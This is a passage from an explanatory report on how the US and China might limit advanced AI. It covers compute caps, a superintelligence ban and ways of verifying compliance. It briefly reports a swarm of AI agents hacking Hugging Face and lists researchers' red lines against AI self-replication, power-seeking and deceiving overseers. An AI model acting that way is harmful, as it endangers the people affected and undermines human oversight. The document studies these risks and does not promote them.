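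Both sides might accept a narrower rule under which developers would test a model before publishing it and hold it back only if it gave real help with weapons of mass destruction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, includes joint US–China standards of this kind among the steps governments could take now. The list accompanies the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Beijing may also come to want restrictions for its own reasons. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that China could start to withhold its models if attackers used them against Chinese interests.

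### Protecting the trained models

Training a leading model takes months and enormous amounts of compute, but a thief can get the model by copying its weights, the files of numbers that training produces. In 2024, researchers at RAND defined five levels of security for these files, the highest of which should withstand the most determined operations by the most capable states. They thought companies could not yet reach that level and would need government help.

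An agreement could require both governments to bring their leading AI companies up to an agreed level of security against theft. Neither government has publicly proposed this to the other, because the thieves American companies fear most are Chinese spies. The 2015 cyber pledge already forbade commercial theft, and Washington says Beijing broke it. A more realistic agreement would cover only thieves both governments fear, such as terrorists and criminal gangs, and would not restrict the two countries' spying on each other.

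The two governments also treat model weights in nearly opposite ways. The United States has been extending its export controls from chips to models. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that, according to legal commentators, Washington first enforced such controls against access to a running AI model in June 2026. China promotes open release at home and abroad, and a company has no reason to guard weights it is about to publish. A Chinese promise to protect weights would therefore mean little unless Beijing gave up open release for its most dangerous models.

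Better security could also make each side more suspicious. Theorists of deterrence by sabotage want governments to be able to see into each other's projects. But a company can protect a model from theft without hiding its size or purpose, and a government could declare both.

### Leaving nuclear command systems alone

A ban would forbid each side from using AI to break into, disrupt or deceive the systems that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders. The idea predates today's AI. In 2014 Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, urged the United States, China and Russia to agree not to hack into one another's nuclear command systems.

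Neither government has offered such a ban. Both endorsed a norm, set out in a 2015 report by UN experts, that states should not deliberately damage other countries' critical infrastructure in peacetime. The opening stage of MIRI's plan would build on that norm with a declaration by both leaders that neither would be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, financial systems, health care or elections. The list omits nuclear command systems, although an attack on them could be the most dangerous of all.

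The strongest objection to the ban is that intelligence agencies want to read an enemy's nuclear communications. An intruder who is only reading looks much like one preparing sabotage, so the ban would have to cover every intrusion, which the agencies would resist. They would have to weigh the intelligence they lost against the danger of being found in the other side's networks during a crisis.

Limiting the ban to AI would also make little sense, because a human hacker who blinds an early-warning radar does the same damage. A rule against interference by any means would be simpler, and defenders could report a breach without proving what tool the attacker used. Washington would probably have to give up more, because in a war over Taiwan, American forces would want to disrupt Chinese command networks, and some of those may carry nuclear as well as conventional orders.

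### The chips on the table, or under it

The remaining options would all limit how strong AI becomes, and bargaining over them is much harder. Suppose the largest training run an American company can afford uses 1,000 units of compute, and the largest Chinese one uses 200. Negotiators might consider three kinds of limit.

| Limit | American run | Chinese run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1,000 | 200 | 5 to 1 |
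| Each side stays at its present level | 1,000 | 200 | 5 to 1 |
| Same cap of 300 for both | 300 | 200, with room to grow to 300 | 1.5 to 1, then equal |
| Same cap of 100 for both | 100 | 100 | Equal |

If the leading country accepted any limit on compute, it would want a freeze, which preserves its advantage, while the country behind would want the same cap for both. The United States and China have the same disagreement over numbers of nuclear warheads.

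US chip controls already act as a one-sided limit on China's AI development. Washington began restricting China's access to advanced chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. A January 2026 rule relaxed them by allowing case-by-case licences for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened them again, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The researcher Haydn Belfield, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), describes the controls as the beginnings of a "de facto non-proliferation regime" for the best AI chips. But they offer China nothing in return, whereas the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave countries that gave up nuclear weapons a right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament.

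American officials do not want to discuss chips and chipmaking equipment. The trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said both were excluded from the September talks, although Beijing has pressed to reopen the subject more consistently than any other, according to Stanciuc. Bessent said in May that the two countries could hold AI talks because "we are in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). On that reasoning, any concession that shrinks the lead also weakens the case for talks.

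China sees the controls as part of the problem an AI agreement should solve. In July Xi opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI and putting one country's security above that of others, according to the Greek site InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). In The New Indian Express' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks what safety cooperation with China would look like if Washington wants it "while also restricting its access to frontier compute".

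The obvious trade would give China more advanced chips in return for accepting limits on advanced AI and some form of inspection. Washington would worry that it could not take the chips back if China later broke the limits. The offer may also be less attractive to China than it was. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few H200s because it was building its own chips, though he thought it was many years behind. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) suggests that the controls may have pushed Chinese developers towards efficient, openly published models, which Washington now complains about.

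The time available to detect cheating also depends on the size of the US lead. Trump has put the lead at one to two years, while *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes about seven months. If Finke's figure is right, a secret Chinese project would need less than a year to catch up with a United States that was keeping its word, so cheating would have to be detected sooner than under a two-year lead.

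### Beijing's answer to a slowdown

The clearest test of Chinese opinion came on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI said they agreed. Amodei argued that slowing AI development worldwide would need China's cooperation, but he also wanted the United States to keep its chip controls so that China could not take the lead.

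Guo replied two days later that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Neither response addressed whether the technology was moving too fast. The essay's second demand made it easy for a Chinese reader to dismiss the first.

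Chinese advisers have since rejected the slowdown itself. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount." He wanted regulators to make AI systems trustworthy without holding back research (Faisal 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). Gao does not speak for the government, but his position is close to its published policy, which gives development and security equal emphasis. Trump's claim that China wants to stop American progress is therefore half right at most. Beijing wants Washington to stop blocking China's progress, and it has never publicly offered to slow its own.

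China has focused its diplomacy on institutions with many members. At the same Shanghai conference that launched the 2025 action plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and warned of an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Fudan University (2026) reports that seven more, including Vietnam and Iran, signed on 31 July. The organisation's stated purpose is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Its members have mostly asked for access to AI, and its published aims include no limits on AI models.

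This creates a problem for a two-country deal. At the launch, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that a handful of countries could not govern AI. If Beijing agreed on limits with Washington alone and pressed other countries to obey them, it would be doing what it has accused the United States of doing.

### Red lines drawn by scientists

Some scientists have tried to avoid the argument about compute by limiting what a model can do. In March 2024, at one of a series of unofficial meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety, Chinese and Western researchers signed a statement in Beijing. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. They said that no AI system should be able to:

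- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could do any of these things.

The main objection is that nobody can say exactly when a system has crossed one of these lines. AI agents already do much of the work of building new AI. If a manager approves that work once a week, whether the system is improving itself without human approval depends on how one reads the rule. The swarm of OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 may have crossed the line on cyberattacks, depending on how much harm counts as serious.

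To enforce the list, the signatories asked governments to make developers register large training runs and wanted developers to show that their systems would stay within the lines. Negotiators could also start with one line, a rule that models must not help people make biological or chemical weapons. The United States and China are already bound by treaties against these weapons, so the rule would extend a promise both have made.

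Even with red lines, the leading country and the one behind it would still disagree. An American company would probably reach each line first and have to stop there while Chinese companies caught up. That seems fair if the line marks a real danger, but an American who doubts the danger would see it only as giving up the lead.

### A cap on training compute

A compute cap is easier to define because developers can count the calculations in a training run. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a worldwide ban on developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of compute, and negotiations on an agency to enforce the ban.

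MIRI's draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². These thresholds are very low; by MIRI's estimate, training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the upper limit. Companies could no longer train at a scale they passed years ago, though people could keep using existing models.

A cap on compute alone also weakens every year, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer calculations. Scher and colleagues estimate that this efficiency improves about threefold a year. After three years, a training run at the cap would produce a model that would take 27 times as much compute to train today. To keep models at the same ability, negotiators would have to lower the cap by then from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²². MIRI proposes also banning research that makes training more efficient. It calls this "normally a bad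 idea" but sees no other way to make a cap last.

Even supporters of a cap disagree about how it should end. Finke found that none of eight arms control and environmental agreements specified conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. A fixed expiry date would be simple, but companies could spend the waiting time preparing to race again. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set out the conditions for continuing AI development safely.

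Finke would also let a country leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, because the fastest builders have completed a leading data centre in about that time. MIRI would require twelve months' notice, and a departing country would have to hand over or destroy its large clusters of AI chips. Those terms would protect the countries that stayed, but they would also make both governments much more reluctant to join.

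### A ban on superintelligence

The most ambitious proposal is to stop anyone from building AI that could overpower humanity. In October 2025 tens of thousands of people, many of them researchers, signed a statement calling for a ban on building such AI until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. MIRI has drafted a treaty for such a ban.

The draft would make the United States and China the only initial members of an executive council that must agree on every major decision, and either could veto the technical staff. Countries would locate their AI chips and move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into monitored buildings. Sixteen such chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years to reach the banned amount of compute. If a government broke the rules and sanctions failed, others could sabotage its project or,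 as a last resort, bomb it. Under the draft, members would not treat a proportionate strike as a provocation.

Tracking chips and watching researchers could help authoritarian governments, but Scher and colleagues argue that a few people in control of a superintelligence would be far worse. They accept that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead" and that neither government is worried enough to sign it, so they describe a path in stages. The two countries would begin with declarations and shared information. They would then give notice of large training runs and confidentially disclose their most consequential systems to each other every year, and only afterwards discuss caps. MIRI's separate list of immediate steps includes AI hotlines between the two governments, and the incident channel announced in September would be such a hotline if it opens.

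Two parts of the design look weak. Because each council member has a veto, either country could block a reduction of the cap, and better methods would gradually make an unchanged cap meaningless. The clause on military strikes is a harder problem, because China and the United States would each have to promise in advance not to treat the other's missile strikes on its data centres as a provocation. MIRI replies that governments will strike anyway if they fear extinction, and that clear rules make such strikes rarer and more limited.

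Politicians have begun to take up the idea, though not those who would negotiate an agreement. In November the US congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the sabotage theory and is now Meta's chief AI officer. He warned that people might not keep control of a system a thousand times smarter than they are. Trump, by contrast, told the Shenzhen meeting that the United States was "proud to be the world leader in superintelligence". He uses the word for AI in general, so a treaty banning "superintelligence" would, as he uses the term, ban the whole technology. Negotiators would need a different term for what they wanted to ban before they could debate banning it.

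## How could either side check that the other was complying?

Either government could check a limit on very large AI training runs reasonably well, because such runs need hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and inspectors can count chips. Neither could reliably check a promise about software, such as one to keep humans in control of weapons. Even for chips, most proposed methods are designs, simulations or small experiments, and nobody has tried them against a government that wanted to cheat.

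### What worked for missiles

According to *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States has treated an agreement as "effectively verifiable" if it was confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond, even if it could not detect every violation. A country with thousands of warheads can tolerate a rival hiding a few, so the checks need to catch only large-scale cheating.

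New START, in force from 2011 until February 2026, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each. A missile counted for the warheads it actually carried, while a heavy bomber counted as one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*. Bombers usually carried no nuclear weapons in peacetime, so there was nothing on board to count. Under the rougher counting rules of an earlier treaty, START I, the United States had more than 5,900 warheads in July 2009, while the Pentagon put the number below 2,200, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*.

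Under New START, the United States and Russia checked each other's weapon counts in three ways. They regularly exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and bombers, with locations, and notified each other of changes. They watched each other's bases by satellite and promised not to interfere with this monitoring. Each could also send inspectors up to 18 times a year to check the lists. Ten visits could go to sites with deployed weapons and eight to sites with only non-deployed ones, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). At a missile base, inspectors picked one missile at short notice and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as inspectors could still count them, the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* notes.

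The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reckoned that New START's 18 inspections a year were equal to 28 under START I, because inspectors checked more on each visit. They also had fewer sites to cover, 35 in Russia instead of 70 across four former Soviet republics. Random checks are more likely to catch cheating when it is large. If Russia had secretly put extra warheads on 25 of 500 missiles, ten random checks a year would have had about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one in the first year (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and a 79 percent chance over three years. If it had done so on 250 missiles, inspectors would almost certainly have found one in the first year.

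Missiles suit this kind of checking because they are large, few and expensive, come from known factories, and have almost no civilian use. When a 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons from their warheads, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

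Verification works only if both sides consent to it. Finke recounts that inspections under New START stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and that Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, alleging American violations.

### What failed for germs

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, has no provision for inspections. A country that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. From around 1972 the Soviet Union secretly built a biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, which employed around 60,000 people, according to the Atlantic Council.

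In 1979 anthrax leaked from a weapons plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Western governments could not prove otherwise. Much of the proof eventually came from defectors, including Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, who defected in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the biological weapons programme existed. The United States and Britain still believed that parts of it continued, and challenged Russia openly as late as 1993, according to *Nuclear blindness*. Western experts could not get into the Defence Ministry's laboratories.

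Inspections might not have caught the programme. Tucker explains in *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Compliance Protocol* that even a small quantity of a germ can be militarily significant, and that a vaccine plant can grow that much in days and remove every trace in hours. The convention also permits work on dangerous germs for defence and medicine, so whether work violates it may depend on intent. Negotiators spent more than six years on a system of declarations, routine visits and short-notice investigations. In 2001 American officials counted 37 serious problems in the draft and rejected it. They concluded that inspections would expose biodefence research and trade secrets without stopping a determined cheat.

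*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma of states that want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. AI resembles biology in this respect. The same model can serve a hospital or an army, and a copy fits on a few disks.

### When inspection gives too much away

American officials in 2001 made a judgment that governments had made many times before. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to limits on weapons is a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors must see enough to detect cheating, but what they see may also help their own government win a war against the country they are inspecting. If any inspection thorough enough to detect cheating would also reveal too much, the two sides cannot make a deal.

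A simplified version of their model shows how much inspection a deal needs. Suppose an agreement is worth 50 points more to a state than an arms race. Arming secretly would reduce the state's payoff by 10 points and have a 40 percent chance of working, which would gain it 100. Before counting the loss of the agreement, the expected gain from cheating is 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 points. The state loses the agreement if the weapon works, because everyone then sees it, or if the attempt fails and monitors catch it. If monitors catch one failed attempt in ten, the state loses the agreement with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46, an expected loss of 23 points, so it cheats. The expected loss reaches 30 points only when monitors catch one in three. If inspections that thorough would also expose the state to an attack with losses of more than 50 points, it does better to refuse them.

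Coe and Vaynman test the idea on historical cases. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could watch a battleship during the years it took to build. They never agreed on limits for armies and air forces, which would have needed inspectors. Britain refused to let them in, partly because they would have discovered how weak it was. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and security service, and American officials took this as a sign of hidden weapons. Iraq had given up its weapons, but the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and was trying to overthrow Saddam. Coe and Vaynman think the 2003 war would not have happened without this trade-off between proving compliance and staying secure. That is hard to test, because the Bush administration had other reasons for the war.

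The 1987 US–Soviet missile treaty is a hopeful precedent for verification. Washington first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not let Soviet inspectors into its own most sensitive plants. The negotiators settled for a sensor at a single factory that showed only whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type.

The trade-off between verification and security is probably worse for AI than for nuclear weapons. An inspector with access to a company's computers could copy its best model, whereas one counting warheads could not take a warhead. Inspectors would also learn where a data centre gets its power and cooling, which a saboteur would need to know. Neither government is used to such openness, since Beijing has long hidden its missiles and Trump has refused to open up the American lead in AI.

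Cryptography offers something like the covers placed over warheads during inspections. A computer can turn any file into a short string of characters, called a fingerprint. Any change to the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the fingerprint. A company could give inspectors a model's fingerprint today and prove next year that it is still using the same model, without showing them what is inside.

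### Why promises about software are hard to check

A digital fingerprint proves that a file has not changed, but not that the file is harmless or that no other version exists. Unlike a missile, software can be copied for free, changed minutes after the inspectors leave, and hidden on a device that fits in a pocket.

If a drone's software requires an operator to approve every strike, American and Chinese inspectors could, in theory, confirm this by examining the code. But that night an engineer could send an update that removes the requirement by changing one setting, and the drone, its radio and the operator's desk would look the same the next morning. Examining the code would also reveal how the drone finds targets and how to fool it, so no army would allow the inspection. Even if the software does require approval, inspectors could not tell from the code whether the officer who pressed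 "approve" had thought about the strike.

Outsiders could still find indirect evidence of whether an army keeps to the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions. Intelligence agencies can read doctrine, watch exercises and count operators. Ten officers who each need 20 seconds per approval can approve at most 1,800 strikes an hour, so if an army with only those ten officers carried out 5,000 strikes in an hour, machines must have decided most of them. This calculation works only for large attacks and only after they have happened.

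The two militaries could also keep signed records of every approval and exchange a cryptographic fingerprint of the records each day. After a disputed strike, one side could disclose the relevant entry and prove that nobody had changed it since the fingerprint was exchanged, but not that the entry was accurate to begin with. Neither government has proposed such a scheme.

The Lima promise that a person will decide on any nuclear launch is clearer, but even harder to inspect. To check it, a foreign inspector would have to study the command system that an attacker would most want to disable. Like the 1998 promise not to aim missiles at each other, the Lima promise depends mainly on each side's interest in keeping it.

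A promise about what openly published models may do is easier to check than other promises about software. When a Chinese company publishes a model, American testers can download it and see whether it helps with a dangerous procedure. Chinese testers cannot do the same with the leading American models, whose developers do not release the weights, so Washington could police such a promise more easily than Beijing could.

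### Why chips are easier to count

Large training runs leave physical traces. Of the eight proposals for AI agreements compared by Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, two would forbid training runs above 10²⁷ operations. The H100, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of measurement, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. In a large run it spends much of its time waiting for data and for other chips, so an effective rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ is reasonable. For a run that lasts 100 days, or 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds:

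10²⁷ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 290,000 chips

These chips would draw about 290 megawatts, roughly as much as 240,000 American homes. A data centre of that size would be hard to hide, which makes it one of the easier parts of AI for the other side to check.

The chips also come from very few companies. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced ones, three firms make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to its data centre. China's growing production of its own chips makes this harder, because inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories.

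No inspector can stop the cap from weakening every year. At the threefold annual gain in efficiency that MIRI estimates, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today would need far fewer chips later:

| When someone trains the same model | Chips needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 290,000 | 290 megawatts |
| In one year | 97,000 | 97 megawatts |
| In two years | 32,000 | 32 megawatts |
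| In three years | 11,000 | 11 megawatts |

Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot data centres down to about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100 chips, because such sites need unusually large cooling equipment for their size. In the test they rely on, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Within about three years, a dangerous training run could need a data centre only just large enough for satellites to find. Builders could hide a larger one by burying it or putting it beside a power station.

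A much lower cap does not solve this. Under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations, the largest legal run would need only about 290 chips for 100 days, and those chips would fit in three containers. MIRI therefore wants governments to count nearly every AI chip instead of looking for buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends the same emphasis. Scher and Thiergart's main worry is that several small sites, linked over the internet, could act as one large one.

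### Chip registries

Researchers disagree less about the methods of verification than about how soon they will be ready. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by whose permission they need. Any country can use satellites, customs records and bank data on its own. Inspections need the host's consent, and tracking devices in chips need the manufacturers' cooperation. The subject has begun to interest scholars in both countries. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published in November by an international group that includes several Chinese researchers, examines what past cooperation between the two countries implies for checking AI commitments.

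Checking would start with a register of chips. The manufacturer would record each chip's serial number and first buyer, later owners would record every sale or move, and inspectors would compare the register with what they find. This needs no new technology, but nobody has a complete register now. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, counted 20.2 million AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million would remain unaccounted for after more tracing, more than three times the number needed today for a run of 10²⁷ operations.

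Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest two ways to keep a register accurate within about a year. The first is to require owners to send in randomly chosen chips within 24 to 48 hours. Data centres already replace failed chips, so this is a small burden for them, and a chip smuggled to another continent will probably arrive late or not at all. They suggest sending the chips to American embassies, which would not suit an agreement with China, but a neutral office could receive them instead.

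The other way is to locate a chip by timing its reply to a message from a trusted server. The chip signs the reply with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Signals in optical cable travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies with a round trip of five milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres from the server. Nvidia is developing such a feature, and a bill to require location checks on exported chips passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million and the servers up to $12.5 million a year.

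A location check that times a chip's responses can't find chips stored in a warehouse, and a cheat who extracts a chip's secret key can respond from anywhere. A fast private cable can also make a distant chip look closer than it would over ordinary internet routes. The political obstacle may be larger. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained hidden tracking or shutdown functions. Beijing would be very unlikely to accept tracking that only Washington controlled.

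### Data-centre inspections

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection of data centres as ready to use now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

Inspectors can check a random sample of a site's chips instead of all of them. If 1 percent of the chips are doing forbidden work, the chance that a sample of 300 includes none of those chips is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so the check has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. This holds whether the site has 30,000 chips or 300,000.

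The probability of detection falls from 95 percent to 78 percent if each check recognises forbidden work only half the time. If instead only 0.1 percent of the chips are misused, it falls to 26 percent, and inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to bring it back to 95 percent. Inspectors must also sample from all the chips that exist, because random checks of declared chips will never find a smuggled one.

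Owners can also deceive inspectors with fake equipment. In 2026 American prosecutors indicted three men linked to the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme involved filling a site with dummy servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines that had already left for China. One defendant allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection. Inspectors can guard against this by switching on a sample of chips and having each sign a message with its built-in key, which a dummy server could not do.

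Until 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency mostly checked the sites that governments declared, and it missed a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. It learned from that failure and now combines its visits with satellite images and other information about each country as a whole.

Rented foreign compute is the equivalent problem for AI. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia, which inspections of sites in the US and China would miss. Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing how much capacity cloud companies provide to each customer. They call the method novel and rate its effectiveness as medium. A customer could evade the audits by renting from several providers through several shell companies, though it would then have to train across slow connections. A US–China agreement would also need the consent of every other country with large data centres, or leverage over the companies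 that run them.

### Watching the network and the power supply

Once inspectors have located the chips, they need to know how the chips are being used. One idea is to limit how quickly groups of chips can communicate, since training needs far more communication than answering users' questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest blocks of 128 chips, with fast links inside each block and very slow ones between blocks.

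Slow links between blocks of chips could make it impractical to train large models while still letting the blocks answer users' questions. To train a model with a trillion adjustable values, the blocks must repeatedly agree on a correction to each one. At one byte per correction, a single exchange takes more than two hours over a link that carries a billion bits a second, and a training run needs many thousands of exchanges. The same link can carry about 20 million words of text a second. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could limit links this way with small changes to existing equipment. A country trying to evade the limit would compress the corrections or exchange them less often, and researchers are steadily improving both techniques. Blocks that only answer questions can also produce training data to improve another model.

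*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes another design, still a schematic, that would put a device on the cable linking a data centre to the outside world. The device would record fingerprints of everything that enters and leaves, and inspectors could later compare them with what the owner had declared.

Power meters may be closer to practical use. During training, thousands of chips calculate together, then pause about once a second to exchange results, so the site's electricity use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Answering users' questions doesn't produce this rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter on the supply to a whole data centre. The simulated meter detected at least 96 percent of training runs within five minutes when the operator did not try to hide them, with false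 alarms in 1 percent of cases.

They then tried eight ways of hiding a run, and only one evaded the meter: varying the amount of work in each cycle so wildly that the rhythm disappears. This hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but over a whole day the meter still caught at least 87 percent of such runs. In small training experiments, the disguise also took 93 to 267 percent more compute to get the same result. If that held at large scale, a hidden run of 10²⁷ operations would need between about 560,000 and 1.06 million chips instead of 290,000.

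These results come from simulated power data, and Kimpson and colleagues have not yet tried the meter at a real site with many chips. The meter detects a rhythm in power use that other kinds of computing can also produce. A cap would allow smaller training runs, so inspectors would still have to find out how large a run was.

### Re-running samples of training

An inspector can check how large a training run was by repeating small parts of it. During training, the developer saves a snapshot of the model at regular intervals and immediately gives the inspector each snapshot's fingerprint. Later the inspector picks a few intervals at random. For each one, the developer hands over the starting snapshot, the data and the code, and a computer that both sides trust repeats the work. If the result matches the next snapshot, the developer probably did what it declared.

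If a developer faked 3 percent of a training run's 10,000 intervals, an inspector who repeated 100 at random would catch it with about 95 percent probability. For a run of 10²⁷ operations, repeating that 1 percent would still take 2,900 chips 100 days. The inspectors would need a substantial data centre of their own, and neither government would want its best model in the other's data centre.

Repeating a training run to check it rarely produces exactly the same numbers, because small rounding differences add up. To address this, *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines quick tests of a model's behavior with occasional repeats of its training. Liu and Sharma have tried the method on models with 100 million to 2 billion adjustable values, far smaller than the leading ones. *OVIG* (2026) compares the direction in which training changes a model and accepts harmless variation up to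 a measured limit. Mathematical proofs that a calculation was done correctly would remove the need to repeat it, but *OVIG* finds that they still require too much computation for routine large-scale training.

Inspectors could then add up all the work the chips had done, a method called compute accounting. A run of 10²⁷ operations takes 29 million chip-days, where a chip-day is one chip working for one day. A country with two million chips has 730 million chip-days a year. If inspectors can explain 96 percent of them, the remaining 4 percent is just enough for one forbidden run, so the accounts have to be very complete. Inspectors must also catch declared work that secretly does something else, such as a run whose data and code the developer designed to pass the repeat test.

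### Secure hardware

The most complete check would come from the chips themselves. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that start only with approved software and keep logs of their activity for confidential analysis. Part of the technology is already common because cloud customers want proof that nobody is reading their data. A protected chip could also run one side's test on the other side's finished model without showing the test or the model to anyone.

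Older chips are harder to trust. Scher and Thiergart describe a separate secure processor in an enclosure that destroys the chip if somebody opens it. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips.

Both versions depend on nobody breaking them, and experience is discouraging. In 2021 Nvidia sold graphics chips that slowed down when owners used them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Wasil and colleagues cite these as a precedent for chips that report forbidden uses. Within weeks Nvidia released software that accidentally removed the limit on one model, and by the following year miners, who have far less money than governments, had found ways round it on others.

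Finding a chip maker that both sides trust is harder, and Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems. Beijing would distrust an American chip that reports to inspectors from inside a Chinese data centre, and Washington would distrust one from Huawei. The two sides would have to examine a common design and then confirm that the finished chips match it, which remains an open research problem.

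### Whistleblowers and intelligence

People can report violations that no device detects. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence as three of their six largely independent ways to verify an agreement, and think these three need the least preparation. The strongest evidence for them is the Soviet biological programme, where defectors revealed what could not be discovered through the treaty. Paying informants may also help. The American securities regulator gives them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties their information leads to, and Wasil and colleagues cite one case in which three people shared $83 million.

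Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a secret project when more people know about it. If each member has a 0.2 percent chance of talking in a given year, a project of 1,000 people has about an 86 percent chance of leaking that year, and a project of 100 has about an 18 percent chance. AI agents already write much of the code at leading laboratories, so a secret project may need fewer and fewer people. A Chinese engineer who spoke to foreigners would also risk prosecution as a spy, unless the agreement gave inspectors the right to interview staff in private. Even then, governments could choose which staff to make available.

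Inspections, meters and repeated training examine only declared chips, so even together they would miss a model that a government trained on smuggled chips at an undeclared site. Intelligence agencies can find such a site through spies, satellites, customs records and employees who talk. But an agency that catches a violation may not want to reveal how it knew, and the accused government can deny an accusation that comes without evidence, as China did when accused of breaking its 2015 cyber pledge.

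### Who would do the checking?

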